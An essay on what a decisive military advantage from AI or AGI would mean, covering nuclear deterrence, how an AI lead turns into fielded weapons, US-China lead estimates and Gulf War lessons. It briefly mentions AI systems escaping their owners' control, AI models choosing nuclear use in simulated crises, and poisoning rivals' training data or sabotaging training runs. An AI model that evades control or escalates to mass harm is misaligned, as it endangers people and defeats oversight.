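# What a "decisive military advantage" from AI would concretely mean

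## Four outcomes that "decisive" can refer to

In debates about national security, a "decisive military advantage" from artificial intelligence usually means the advantage that would go to the first state to build artificial general intelligence (AGI). AGI is AI that can do most cognitive work at least as well as skilled people, though definitions vary. OpenAI's charter defines it as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable" work, while *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, requires human-level performance on a wide variety of tasks. Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best humans in nearly all cognitive work. Some writers attribute the decisive advantage to AGI and others to superintelligence, which many writers expect to follow once AI can do the research that improves AI.

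The claim has prominent backers. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote in *The Free World Must Prevail*, part of his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*, that "whoever leads on superintelligence will have a decisive military advantage". Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, a leading AI company, compares a nation with powerful AI to an army of World War II Marines, and a nation three years behind to an army of medieval swordsmen, in *Policy on the AI Exponential* (2026). The most sweeping version of the claim is that the winner of the race will "rule the world". *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI* (Goldstein and Salib, 2025) cites that phrase and disputes the claim.

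None of this specifies what the advantage decides, against whom, or for how long. Amodei's comparison of Marines with medieval swordsmen describes a battle, and the swordsmen had no missiles that could destroy the Marines' home cities. In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) asks Amodei which capabilities the lead is in, how large it is, and how a better model turns into military domination. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) finds that proponents of racing seem to imagine some level of AI that is decisive against anyone with weaker AI, even AI just one level below. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes a version in which the leader keeps a "durable advantage" indefinitely, but a state could win a war without a lasting advantage.

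"Decisive" can refer to at least four outcomes: winning a conventional war, disarming a nuclear rival, coercing a rival without fighting, and dominating the world permanently. Nuclear deterrence accounts for most of the differences between them.

### How nuclear deterrence works

Deterrence means dissuading an opponent from acting by making the action look too dangerous or too uncertain. Nuclear powers deter each other with the threat of retaliation. Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, and Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace explained in an interview with the 80,000 Hours podcast that this depends on second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after absorbing a first strike. The number of warheads matters less than whether enough of them would survive. When both sides can count on that, a first strike is suicidal,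 a condition strategists call mutual assured destruction. *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (Pimpale, 2026) dates this condition to the late 1950s.

Nuclear states spread their weapons over different kinds of launcher so that some will survive an attack. The United States has a "triad" of land-based missiles, submarine-launched missiles and bombers. The land-based missiles sit in hardened silos. An enemy knows where the silos are but needs almost a direct hit to destroy one. Submarines can stay submerged for months, and a single one may hold as many as 200 warheads. Russia and China also drive missiles around on large trucks, which the United States does not do, according to Winter-Levy, because the public would not accept it. Britain relies on submarines alone. Many nuclear states also have a policy of launch on warning, which means they would fire after detecting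 an attack but before it lands, so that even missiles in vulnerable silos might be used.

A counterforce attack targets an opponent's military forces, above all its nuclear weapons. A countervalue attack targets cities, food and industry, and retaliation would normally take this form. A state that wants to disarm its rival therefore has to hit weapons, many of them hidden, while a state that wants to deter needs to be able to hit only cities, which do not move. Pimpale, in *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage*, points out that deterrence also requires leaders who are alive and willing to order the second strike, and an attacker who cares about the damage. Good shelters or a working missile defence would therefore weaken deterrence even without a counterforce attack.

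A formula in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a game-theoretic paper on the AGI race, puts the attacker's reasoning in compact form. Let π be the probability that a first strike destroys the enemy's arsenal before it can retaliate, D the destruction the attacker suffers if the strike fails, and I the fixed cost of trying. Waiting preserves the status quo and counts as zero. The strike then breaks even when the prize is worth

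V* = (I + (1 − π) × D) / π

If D is 100 and I is ignored, a strike with a 10% chance of success is worthwhile only if the prize is worth more than 900. The threshold falls to 100 at a 50% chance and about 11 at 90%. For a leader who calculates this way, deterrence therefore weakens considerably even before success is certain. The formula does not apply to a leader who would not risk one city for any prize. The same paper assumes that AGI would remove the second strike altogether and that the first state to reach it would dominate the other in every domain, which combines all four outcomes in a single assumption.

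Deterrence also protects only the things for which a state would plausibly risk its own destruction, such as its territory and the survival of its government. Winter-Levy describes contests between nuclear powers as depending on a "balance of nerves", in which the side that cares more about the issue can accept more risk. Goldstein and Salib note that American nuclear weapons did not stop Russia from invading Ukraine, because Americans did not have enough at stake there to risk a Russian counterstrike.

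### The outcomes, with the United States and China as rivals

Suppose that the United States reaches AGI first and China trails. Nothing in the definitions depends on which of them is ahead.

*Conventional victory* means defeating an opponent's non-nuclear forces well enough to achieve the aim of the war. In a hypothetical case, China sends an invasion fleet towards Taiwan. American drones and missiles, which AI has helped to design and direct, sink most of it within a week. The troops already ashore surrender, and Beijing calls off the invasion. The Chinese government is still in power and still has all its nuclear missiles. The United States has won because its aim was to keep Taiwan out of Chinese hands. If it had wanted to change the government in Beijing, the same battle would have achieved very little.

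A *disarming strike* removes a rival's ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons. Older texts call it a "splendid first strike". In one version, American weapons destroy China's silos, missile trucks, bombers and submarines within an hour or so, and interceptors shoot down the few missiles that China launches. In another, the attack cuts the networks that carry the launch order, and the missiles stay unused until other weapons destroy them. China may still have its army and factories, but it can no longer destroy an American city, while the United States can still destroy Chinese ones. Pimpale expects a state in that position to have to surrender.

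Scholars and policymakers disagree about how complete the strike must be. According to Winter-Levy, most academic specialists would consider destroying 90% of an arsenal close to meaningless, because the remaining tenth would still devastate the attacker. American policy, however, has long treated losing two cities as very different from losing twenty. The definition therefore depends partly on how much damage a government would accept, which is a political judgement that better sensors cannot settle.

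*Coercion* means getting a rival to act, or to refrain from acting, by threat instead of by defeating it in war. Suppose the United States shows China what its new weapons can do and demands that China give up its military bases in the South China Sea, and China dismantles them without a fight. Because the demand was to change something China was already doing, this is *compellence*, a term from the economist and strategist Thomas Schelling. A warning not to invade Taiwan would have been *deterrence*, which tells the target not to start something. Deterrence is harder to confirm than compellence because it produces no visible retreat when it works, and outsiders may never learn whether the threat was the reason nothing happened.

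The threat behind a demand can be a disarming strike that the United States never carries out. Pimpale calls the ability to make such a strike without suffering retaliation "nuclear primacy", and expects it to bring enormous leverage even if no one uses the weapons. The threat could also be something else, such as a cyberattack or the loss of trade.

*Permanent dominance* means that one actor can stop all others from ever catching up or resisting. Suppose that in 2070 Chinese engineers try to train a powerful AI model, and the United States disables their data centre by the evening. It does the same in Russia, India and France. For decades no government has built a weapon without Washington's permission, and no alliance of governments could change this. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's term "decisive strategic advantage" refers to this kind of advantage, one large enough for complete world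 domination. This may be a much higher standard than being able to threaten destruction, as the EA Forum's *Decisive strategic advantage* observes, because the dominant actor may also have to be safe from attacks that nobody has invented yet.

Pimpale turns Bostrom's idea into a test that is easier to apply. The actor must be able to stop everyone else from developing technology stronger than its own, while its own development continues. An enforceable treaty could in principle pass this test without a war. In a later post, *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?*, he counts disarming all other nuclear states simultaneously as sufficient. Disarmament alone would not meet the first test, because a disarmed China, for example, would still have its physicists and factories and could rebuild unless somebody kept stopping it.

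### Advantage and decision

An advantage is a difference in capability, such as better drones or faster planning, while a decision is a situation in which the opponent can no longer prevent the result. People who write about AI and war often conflate the two, but an opponent facing a very large advantage may still be able to prevent the result.

Each outcome takes different means to prevent. To prevent an American victory at Taiwan, China needs forces that can still cross the strait and stay there. To make a disarming strike fail, it might need only one surviving submarine. To resist coercion, it has to refuse American demands and be ready to bear the consequences. Any state, not only China, could prevent permanent American dominance if it can keep a laboratory running beyond American reach. An American lead could therefore be decisive at Taiwan without being decisive for the other three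 outcomes.

In *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence* (2025), Alex Weisiger, a political scientist at the University of Pennsylvania, expects AGI to bring real military advantages but doubts they would decide much between great powers. Weisiger argues that armies facing heavy firepower disperse, hide and give up ground to gain time. An AGI might find the easiest route through such a defence, but that route "would still be far from free". Even a decisive battlefield victory may not produce the political result the winner wants. The United States defeated Iraq's armed forces but could not impose the form of government it wanted there, and not for lack of military capacity. CNAS makes a similar point about AGI in general, that the state that has it would still have to convert it into power and could fail.

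A military advantage may also fail to be decisive because the state that holds it is unwilling to use it. The United States had nuclear weapons for several years before the Soviet Union did, but it did not attack. According to Winter-Levy, its leaders did not think the public would tolerate a preemptive strike. In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), AI models played the leaders of rival states in simulated nuclear crises. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 held nuclear superiority, by 57% to 43%, but won none of its open-ended games because the opposing models did not expect it to use the weapons. In games with a deadline, it did use them and won 75%. Models in a game are weak evidence about governments, but the result shows how a state with a superior arsenal can fail to win when its opponent does not believe it will use the weapons.

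Writers differ on whether the definition should include willingness to use the advantage. Bostrom separates the ability to dominate from the will to do it. Pimpale includes "plausible political will", because a weapon its owner would never use can hardly be decisive. His example is a biological weapon that kills 99% of humanity, which a terrorist group might release but a democracy would not. Under his definition, one actor might have a decisive strategic advantage while another with identical technology does not.

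### Why the outcomes do not form a ladder

The outcomes range from conventional victory to permanent dominance, but achieving one does not necessarily bring a state closer to the next. Goldstein and Salib consider a conflict in the South China Sea in which China is ahead in AGI. By convention, nuclear powers neither use nor threaten nuclear weapons in their proxy wars, and the side with the stronger conventional forces can generally expect to win. China might therefore expand across the region despite American opposition, and the United States could not credibly threaten nuclear war to stop it. But winning this regional war would not make American submarines any easier to find. China would be no closer to disarming the United States, and invading American territory would still risk nuclear retaliation.

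With the Americans gone, Beijing might force a small neighbour to keep its fishing boats out of disputed waters by threatening the country's ports. Conquest would be much harder, because Chinese troops would have to land, take the cities and then govern people who did not want them there. China could be unable to do this even while its threats against the ports still worked.

A state that can carry out a disarming strike also does not automatically get the other outcomes. Weisiger doubts that even a reliable nuclear monopoly would settle everyday international disputes, given how often nuclear powers have struggled against opponents without nuclear weapons. The state faces a further difficulty if its means of disarming the other side has to stay secret. Pimpale separates capabilities that a state can reveal and still use from those that stop working once the other side knows of them. If China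 found a flaw in the networks that carry American launch orders, it could exploit the flaw in a surprise attack. But if it mentioned the flaw in a negotiation, American engineers would start looking for it that day, so Chinese leaders could gain from it only by attacking.

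## How a lead in AI becomes weapons in the field

All four outcomes need weapons, sensors and trained people, so a state that leads in AI has to turn its lead into these before it gains much militarily. Better AI speeds up the research that produces a working design, then engineers test the design and factories build it in quantity. The military trains with the new equipment and works out a doctrine, an agreed way of fighting with it, before the state has a force it can use. Cyber weapons don't need factories and can go through the other steps faster, but drones, interceptors and submarine-hunting sensors have to go through every step.

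### The steps from a model to a usable force

*AI and International Security* (Pruet, Makanju and colleagues, 2026), an OpenAI paper that draws on interviews with national security leaders, gives an example of what faster research could mean. If AI makes progress in undersea sensing ten times faster by 2030, then by 2040 the field would have made a century of progress at the old pace. The US Navy plans twelve Columbia-class submarines to carry nuclear missiles, and their value as a deterrent depends on being hard to find. Before the last of the twelve first deployed, the science of finding submarines would be fifty years ahead of where planners would have expected it to be when that submarine retired.

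The tenfold figure is an assumption. Pruet and colleagues found very few measurements of AI's effect on science, and the expert opinions they collected differ widely. Microsoft's chief executive wants to compress 250 years of chemistry and materials science into 25. The computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan warn that AI might slow science, because better predictions from a wrong theory could lead researchers to hold on to it for longer.

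AI research itself has better measurements. A small team from METR, a group that evaluates AI models, spent eleven weeks examining internal data and interviewing staff for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports the result. Anthropic is improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its earlier pace, and METR tentatively credits AI assistance with about 80% of the current acceleration. The estimated speed-up ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how the benchmarks are analysed, and it falls to 1.4 when the comparison includes other companies' models. So the measured speed-up is well short of tenfold, even in a field whose experiments run on computers. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, also see a growing gap between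 what AI can do on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones. When they had frontier AI agents write research papers, expert reviewers rejected the papers.

Weapons research also needs physical experiments, which limit how much AI can speed it up. A ten-year project to develop a sea drone that hunts invasion ships might take six years of thinking and four of experiments. If AI did the thinking ten times faster, the project would take 4.6 years, a little more than twice as fast. Even if the thinking were instant, the project would still take four years.

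AI could greatly shorten the design step. Pimpale expects one engineer to do the work of many, leaving people to run experiments and meet others in person. Defence contractors must hire from a limited pool of workers with security clearances. A government would have to clear an AI only once and could then run as many copies as its computers allowed. Pimpale says AI is less mature in mechanical and electrical engineering than in software, but expects those fields to follow.

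Once a sea drone has been designed, someone still has to test it in the water. Simulation can help engineers choose which ten of a thousand designs are worth building, but a simulator contains only the physics its makers knew to include, and a hull takes just as long to corrode whether a person or an AI designed it. Kapoor and colleagues describe the same problem in medicine, where AI may well find drugs faster while clinical trials still take years. Some weapons can't be tested realistically at all. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, a collection by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), the political scientist James Fearon argues that no state could test a first strike against a nuclear arsenal under real conditions. The defender can also use decoys, move its weapons at random and cut its networks off from the outside.

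Weapons production depends on factories, materials, electricity and skilled workers, and the country with the better AI may be slower at it. Dan Wang, in Freedom Frequency's *America and China* (2026), reports that China has added nearly 2,000 gigawatts of generating capacity since 2020, against roughly 200 in the United States. China has 39 nuclear power plants under construction, and the United States has none. These figures cover power plants rather than weapons, but they suggest that China can currently build large physical things faster.

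A navy that receives ten thousand sea drones still has to decide who commands them, how they work with submarines and aircraft, and what they should do when they lose contact. Germany's Blitzkrieg is the usual historical example. *National Power After AI* (2021), from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes it as a new way of using motor vehicles and radios, which Germany's opponents also had. Richard Danzig, a former US Secretary of the Navy, told Pruet and colleagues that AI's military impact depends less on the technology than on the "assimilation process", meaning how an organisation absorbs it.

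The time assimilation takes varies widely. Narayanan and Kapoor, in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), argue that in safety-critical fields the use of AI lags decades behind its invention. A military that fears defeat will probably accept risks that a hospital would not, so the lag may be shorter in wartime. In peacetime it may still last decades, because a navy will face an inquiry for losing a drone in an exercise but not for never buying it.

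Even a usable force is only one of the ways in which AGI could change the balance between states. Jacob Stokes, who wrote the CNAS study *Superpowers and AGI*, lists five mechanisms:

- faster economic growth and greater productive capacity
- influence over the global information environment
- new military capabilities
- large-scale misalignment or loss of control, meaning AI systems that pursue aims their owners did not intend or that their owners cannot stop
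- political effects that follow from the other changes

Only the third leads directly to weapons. Productive capacity helps with the factory step. Loss of control could leave the leader worse off than if it had never been ahead. Political effects could too, which is presumably why Stokes recommends programmes to cushion AGI's effects on society.

Stokes does not expect AGI to turn into power automatically. A state would need it to perform specific valuable tasks, and to do so more cheaply than the alternatives. Stokes bases this argument on history and current US-China competition, in a scenario where AGI is imminent or already exists, and does not estimate how long any of it would take.

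### How long the advantage lasts

A simple calculation shows what the slow steps do to a lead. Call the time from a finished design to a usable force the *fielding time*. It covers testing, production, training and doctrine. The *window* is the period in which the leader has the weapon in service and the rival does not:

window = AI lead + rival's fielding time − leader's fielding time

Suppose the United States is two years ahead of China in AI, and that this AI speeds up research tenfold. In those two years, American researchers do design work that would previously have taken 20 years, while Chinese researchers do two years' worth. The United States is then 18 years of design work ahead.

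If fielding a new design takes five years, the first American weapons enter service in about year 5. China reaches the same level of AI in year 2, produces the design and has its own version in service in about year 7. The American advantage in the field lasts about two years, and China has up to five years of warning before it begins.

China can do the 18 years of design work in 1.8 calendar years because its researchers also become ten times faster once they have the AI. If the lead is L years and AI multiplies the speed of research by s, the rival reaches any advanced design L − L/s years after the leader. A larger speed-up widens the gap in years of design work, but the calendar delay can never exceed the AI lead.

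The table changes one or two numbers at a time. All figures are in years, and the last column assumes the rival notices the programme on its first day.

| Case | AI lead | Rival's fielding time | Leader's fielding time | Window | Longest warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting example | 2 | 5 | 5 | 2 | 5 |
| AI lead doubles before the rival catches up | 4 | 5 | 5 | 4 | 5 |
| Sabotage delays the rival's factories | 2 | 7 | 5 | 4 | 5 |
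| Only the leader automates its factories | 2 | 5 | 2 | 5 | 2 |
| Both automate their factories | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Rival builds faster | 2 | 3 | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| Leader's military adapts slowly | 2 | 5 | 8 | −1 | 8 |

In the last case the rival has the weapon a year before the country that invented it.

The calculation assumes that the rival wants the same weapon, but it may not. If the rival has a cheap countermeasure, it can close the window without matching the weapon, and it can start on the countermeasure before its AI has caught up. The calculation also assumes a clear starting date. Stokes thinks AGI might not emerge at a distinct moment or in a way that others can observe. If so, neither government would know how far along the calculation's timeline it was.

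Five years of warning is therefore an upper limit. Shipyards, test ranges and rocket launches are hard to hide, but research may leave few traces. Pruet and colleagues think it might be essentially impossible for outsiders to detect an advance made inside a small data centre. If China noticed the American programme only when the factories went up in year 3, it would have two years of warning.

The formula also covers only one weapon at a time. A leader that fields a new generation every year could stay two years ahead indefinitely, even though each weapon loses its advantage after two years.

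### What could stretch the lead or close it

So far the lead has stayed constant at two years. It would grow if better AI helped the leader improve its AI faster than the rival could. *Decisive Economic Advantage* (Sytsma, 2026), a study for the research organisation RAND, models two competing economies and tracks the gaps between them in AI quality, how widely they use AI, and hardware. In the model, better AI leads to wider use, wider use produces experience that improves the AI, and the income pays for more hardware.

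Sytsma ran thousands of simulations under a wide range of assumptions. In some, imitation and slow investment eroded the lead, while in others the feedbacks passed a threshold and even a modest lead kept growing. Self-improving AI is enough to produce the second result but is not necessary for it. The model assumes that AGI works reliably and can replace human labour perfectly, so the results show that a lead could compound but are weak evidence of how likely that is. The model covers only economies, but a state would use the hardware and income in it to build weapons.

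Recent data show AI progress speeding up. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) examines figures OpenAI published on how well its models predict text before later training. The error on OpenAI's own test set has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 through 2025. If Chinese laboratories speed up equally, the lead stays the same in months, but a rival seven months behind would face a larger difference in capability than before, because each month contains more progress.

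The leader could lengthen its lead by sabotaging the rival's data centres or chip supply, and the rival could shorten it by doing the same to the leader. Pimpale's list of options for the rival includes disrupting supply chains, poisoning training data and sabotaging training runs, but he thinks these would work only before the leader had trained sufficiently capable AI. In Sytsma's simulations, a follower likewise gains much more by acting while the economic gap is small. Theft would also shorten the lead, and Stokes recommends that the United States prepare to steal or reverse engineer AGI technology if China gets it first.

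A long warning period is therefore not necessarily calm. According to Pruet and colleagues, the trailing state has little reason to attack if AI's benefits arrive gradually as computing grows, because it can accept the result, but it has a stronger reason to strike first if a small lead suddenly brings a decisive advantage. A government that believes it has time to respond is less likely to attack, so the slow steps may help keep the peace as long as both sides know about them.

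Officials may not know how long a lead in AI would last. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports on six runs of a RAND exercise in which participants learned of a $200 billion Chinese programme to reach AGI within twelve months, and then that an American company claimed to have reached it. Participants wanted the government to be able to judge quickly whether AGI gives a lasting first-mover advantage. Those who thought it did favoured more aggressive responses, which would have meant bypassing the government's usual procedures. This is only what people said in a game, but it shows how much a government's response can depend on a guess about how long a lead would last.

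### The size of the American lead in late 2026

The actual lead is well short of two years. Wang puts the leading American laboratories six to nine months ahead of their Chinese counterparts as of November 2026. Epoch AI, a research group that combines many benchmarks into one capability index, finds that Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to fourteen. *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) gives a gap of up to nine months. If fielding took both countries five years, these leads would give the United States a window of six to nine months, which one extra year in American shipyards would eliminate.

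Other descriptions make the gap sound smaller. Samm Sacks of Johns Hopkins University calls it "narrow and fragile" in *As the world debates the risks of AI* (Chan and Castillo, 2026). Caixin Global (2026), citing Stanford's AI Index, reported in April that the best American model was only 2.7% ahead. That figure is a difference in scores and can't be converted into months. Two models can score almost the same on a test that is easy for both and still differ greatly on harder work.

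All of these comparisons rely on public models. Kaplan (2026) published Anthropic's internal results in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. The Chinese technology outlet 机器之心 (2026) pointed out that these results include three models from August, September and November that Anthropic had not released. The November model is well ahead of Fable 5.2, the company's strongest public model. A government with access to such models could be further ahead than the public figures suggest, unless Chinese laboratories are holding back models of their own.

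The United States also has far more computing power than China, roughly seven times as much by Wang's estimate. Segal, in *The AI Balance of Power*, puts the American share of the total performance of the world's AI chip clusters at about 75% and China's at 15%, as of May 2025. Such a lead is close to the tenfold advantage in AI computing that Pruet and colleagues consider, though they leave open whether it would let a nation make scientific discoveries decisively faster than its adversary. In AI itself, a large advantage in computing has so far given the United States a lead of months. That is an imperfect guide to the lead it would give in weapons, because Chinese laboratories can learn from American models that anyone may use but could not learn as easily from a secret weapons programme.

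A military may not be able to use the chips its country has. Pruet and colleagues propose measuring how long it takes for computing capacity to be ready after a government decides to use it for a national purpose. A country with more chips in private hands could be slower in a crisis than one with fewer chips and closer ties between its companies and its armed forces.

### How quickly the lead spreads

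Algorithms, the methods for building and training models, spread through papers and the people who know them. Kaplan wrote in December 2026 that algorithmic progress has dominated the growth of AI capabilities in recent years, and that Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with fewer than 10^26 operations, less than outsiders had assumed. If better methods account for most of the lead, a rival that learns them can recover much of it without matching American data centres. Anthropic evidently takes this seriously, since it removed from the published assessment most of the evidence that METR found most informative, to keep information from other AI developers.

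A rival that copies a laboratory's methods may not get all of the laboratory's gains. Many methods help more as the amount of computing grows, as Davidson (2026) explains in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* In an example with invented numbers, one technique makes a small training run 1.1 times as efficient and a very large run four times as efficient, so a country with few chips would gain less from copying it. Some of the progress also comes from data. For *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models with combinations of public methods and public datasets from 2019 to 2025. Better data made training 12 times as efficient, and better methods 3.7 times. A rival that learned a laboratory's methods but not its data might get the smaller part of the gain, though nobody has shown that the same split holds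 at the largest scale. Kaplan himself calls computing perhaps the most important resource for AI research, since researchers need it to discover new methods.

A trained model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, can spread much faster than the skill to produce them. A thief who copies the weights needs only enough chips to run the model. Many companies also publish their weights for anyone to download, which lets countries run models they could never train themselves. According to Epoch AI, the best of these open-weight models have been about four months behind the best closed ones since January 2026. Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot announced in July, ranked third on one independent index, behind one model from Anthropic and one from OpenAI (scaling01, 2026, *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*).

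Chinese laboratories have also relied on distillation, which means training a model on the answers of a better one. Wang says this kept them close behind for a while, but American companies are now trying to prevent it. He used to think China was better placed in the long run, but has changed his mind, mainly because the gap in computing keeps widening and Chinese chips will need at least another decade to come close to competing with the best American ones. The lead could therefore grow, though it would have to more than double to reach the two years in the worked example.

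### Could AI speed up the slow steps as well?

People who expect a decisive advantage reply that sufficiently advanced AI would shorten the fielding time too. Robots could assemble the drones, and AI could find suppliers, lay out factories, write the safety documents and train crews in simulation. Pimpale argues that much of the gain would not need robots, because much of the labour in aerospace manufacturing is engineering, legal and compliance work. In this view, a country with superintelligence would not have to wait for its ministries to adapt, since AI would run the organisations that matter. According to Kapoor and colleagues, many heads of AI companies hold the general view that superintelligence will remove such obstacles.

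They disagree with it. They expect AI to keep improving quickly, but they think its effects will depend on how fast people and organisations change. They do not treat this speed as fixed, and they criticise people who point to clinical trials without asking whether drug testing could be faster. The same question applies to weapons. In the example, some of the five years of fielding time is spent on construction and on testing and training at sea, and some is spent waiting for a committee to approve a contract. A frightened government could remove much of this waiting without any help from AI.

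If only the leader shortens its fielding time, from five years to two, the window grows from two years to five and the rival's warning time falls to two years. This is the leader's best case, but it requires the rival's factories to stay slow even after the rival has the same AI. If the rival automates as well, the window returns to two years, but the warning time stays short, which may matter more. In an interview with Luisa Rodriguez of 80,000 Hours, Nikita Lalwani and Sam Winter-Levy accept that very fast AI progress could create periods of vulnerability before other states have time to adapt.

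Ordinary factories would also have to build the first automated ones. If the United States needed three years to build them and another two to produce, test and learn to use the drones, the first drones would still enter service in year 5. But from then on the United States could replace its losses or double its fleet much faster than China, until China's own automated factories opened about two years later.

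## Winning a conventional war

What a state must do to win a conventional war depends on its aim. It may need to take territory or only to hold what it has, and destroying the enemy's forces can help with either. In 1991 an American-led coalition went to war to drive Iraq out of Kuwait. It succeeded in about six weeks and destroyed much of the Iraqi army, although Saddam Hussein stayed in power.

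A military needs five capabilities to win, and AI could plausibly improve all of them:

- *Finding targets.* Software can combine satellite images, radar and intercepted radio signals to locate ships, launchers and headquarters.
- *Striking at scale.* Autonomous drones can attack thousands of targets without needing a pilot for each.
- *Protecting its own forces.* Air defence, jamming, decoys and plain digging all contribute.
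- *Disrupting enemy command.* A cyberattack could cut commanders off from their units or feed them false information.
- *Replacing losses.* Factories have to build weapons about as fast as the enemy destroys them.

A weakness in one of these can keep a state from fully using its lead in another. A state with perfect sensors but only 400 missiles, for example, can hit at most 400 targets.

### The Gulf War

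Leopold Aschenbrenner uses the 1991 Gulf War in *Situational Awareness* to show what a lead of 20 to 30 years in military technology can do. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army and plenty of time to prepare its defences. The coalition had roughly equal numbers at best, though attackers normally want three to five times as many troops as an entrenched defender. The ground war lasted 100 hours. The coalition had 292 dead and lost 31 tanks, while Iraq had 20,000 to 50,000 dead and lost more than 3,000 tanks. Aschenbrenner thinks a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be just as decisive, because it would compress decades of military research into a few years.

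Estimates of losses in the Gulf War vary, but all show a one-sided coalition victory. US Central Command estimated in March 1991 that Iraq had lost 3,700 of its 4,280 tanks, according to GulfLINK, a US military website. About half of the 292 coalition deaths came from accidents and other causes besides enemy fire. In *Victory Misunderstood* (1996), the defence analyst Stephen Biddle counts 240 dead among 795,000 coalition troops, or fewer than one in 3,000. Israel's rate in the Six-Day War of 1967, also a one-sided victory, was more than ten times higher. Almost nobody predicted so few coalition casualties. The best published forecast was three times too high, and some official projections were reportedly more than 200 times too high.

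Biddle does not think better technology alone explains the result. About 2,000 Iraqi tanks survived the air campaign, and the elite Republican Guard fought back. At the Battle of 73 Easting, Iraqi soldiers kept firing rifles at American tanks a few hundred metres away, and they counterattacked after dark. The Iraqis lost 113 armoured vehicles, while Iraqi fire destroyed one American vehicle. This battle does not fit the political scientist John Mueller's explanation in *The Perfect Enemy* that Iraq's army was too weak and demoralised to put up a fight.

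The quality of American tanks does not explain it either. The US Marines fought mainly in 1960s tanks without thermal sights, which detect heat through darkness and dust, yet they lost fewer tanks than the Army did. At the Army's training centre in the Mojave Desert, a skilled opposing force with simulated Soviet T-72s, the model Iraq's best units used, had almost always beaten units with the most modern American tanks over hundreds of mock battles.

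The Iraqis had made mistakes that a well-trained army would avoid. They piled sand around their vehicles for protection, but the piles didn't stop shells and showed attackers where to aim on an otherwise flat desert. American crews saw their shells pass through the sand and the vehicle behind it and continue into the distance. The Iraqis' forward observation posts were destroyed before they sent a warning, and no commander recognized their silence as a sign of attack. After weeks of bombing, Iraqi crews had also learned to run for the air-raid shelters when they heard explosions, so many tanks were probably empty when the ground attack began.

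Biddle argues that American technology was so effective because it could exploit these mistakes. To test this, he used a computer re-creation of 73 Easting that let researchers refight the battle with one or two things changed. The US Army and the Institute for Defense Analyses built the re-creation. The table shows American losses in each version.

| American force | Iraqi positions | Iraqi warning | American vehicles lost |
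|---|---|---|---|
| As in the real battle | Exposed | None | 2 |
| As in the real battle | Dug in | None | 5 |
| As in the real battle | Exposed | Received | About 2 |
| As in the real battle | Dug in | Received | Almost 50 |
| No thermal sights | Exposed | None | 16 |
| No thermal sights | Exposed | Received | 39 |
| No thermal sights or air supremacy | Exposed | None | 40 |
| Poorly trained, arriving in small groups | Exposed | None | More than 25 |

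When the Iraqis correct both mistakes, the Americans lose more than 70% of their vehicles, even though their tanks, crews and aircraft are the same. Iraqi losses fall from 86 to about 30. A properly dug-in tank stays below ground level until its crew sees a target, so the thermal sights can't detect it at long range.

This is only limited comfort for a competent peer. In the versions where the Iraqis correct only one mistake, the Americans still annihilate them. Biddle concludes that the more advanced the attacker's technology, the fewer mistakes a defender can make safely. Every army makes some, and an AI monitoring the whole front might find them within minutes. But AI could equally help the defender correct mistakes like Iraq's. Even a program far from the best in the world could detect that a tank is sitting above ground or that an observation post has stopped reporting.

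The simulation covers one battle in a flat desert with the weapons of 1991. If the leader had a sensor that could find tanks below ground, even a skilled defender could not protect its tanks by digging them in. The Gulf War therefore does not refute Aschenbrenner, but it is weak evidence for what a lead would do against China. CNAS (2021) judged that China and Russia were too capable for American forces to gain the kind of information advantage they had over Iraq. That judgement predates today's AI, but China has since become a leading AI power itself.

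### Trading quality against numbers

An AI lead would probably give a state better weapons, but its rival might have a larger number of weapons. During the First World War, the English engineer Frederick Lanchester devised two simple models of this trade-off between quality and quantity.

Let A and B be the numbers of units on each side, and let a and b be the rates at which one unit on each side destroys enemy units. If every unit can fire at any enemy, each side's losses depend only on how many enemies are shooting:

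dA/dt = −b × B

dB/dt = −a × A

Dividing one equation by the other and integrating gives a quantity that stays the same throughout the battle:

a × A² − b × B² = constant

Side A wins if the constant is positive. Under this *square law*, a force's strength grows with the square of its size, because a larger force fires more shots and also has more units for the enemy to destroy. A force outnumbered 3 to 1 therefore needs units that are nine times as effective to draw.

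The *linear law* applies when units cannot concentrate their fire, for instance because they meet in separate duels or shoot blindly into an area. With blind fire, the number of hits also depends on how many targets are in the area:

dA/dt = −b × A × B

dB/dt = −a × A × B

The constant is now a × A − b × B, so a force outnumbered 3 to 1 needs units only three times as effective to match its opponent.

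The choice between the square law and the linear law can change which side wins. ScienceBlog's *The Next War Will Be Won by Whoever Has the Most Expendable Robots* gives the example of 300 autonomous jets against 950 simpler drones, with each jet nine times as effective as a drone. Under the square law, the jets' strength is 9 × 300² = 810,000 and the drones' is 950² = 902,500, so the drones win with about 304 left. Under the linear law, the jets' strength is 9 × 300 = 2,700 and the drones' is 950, so the jets win with about 194 left.

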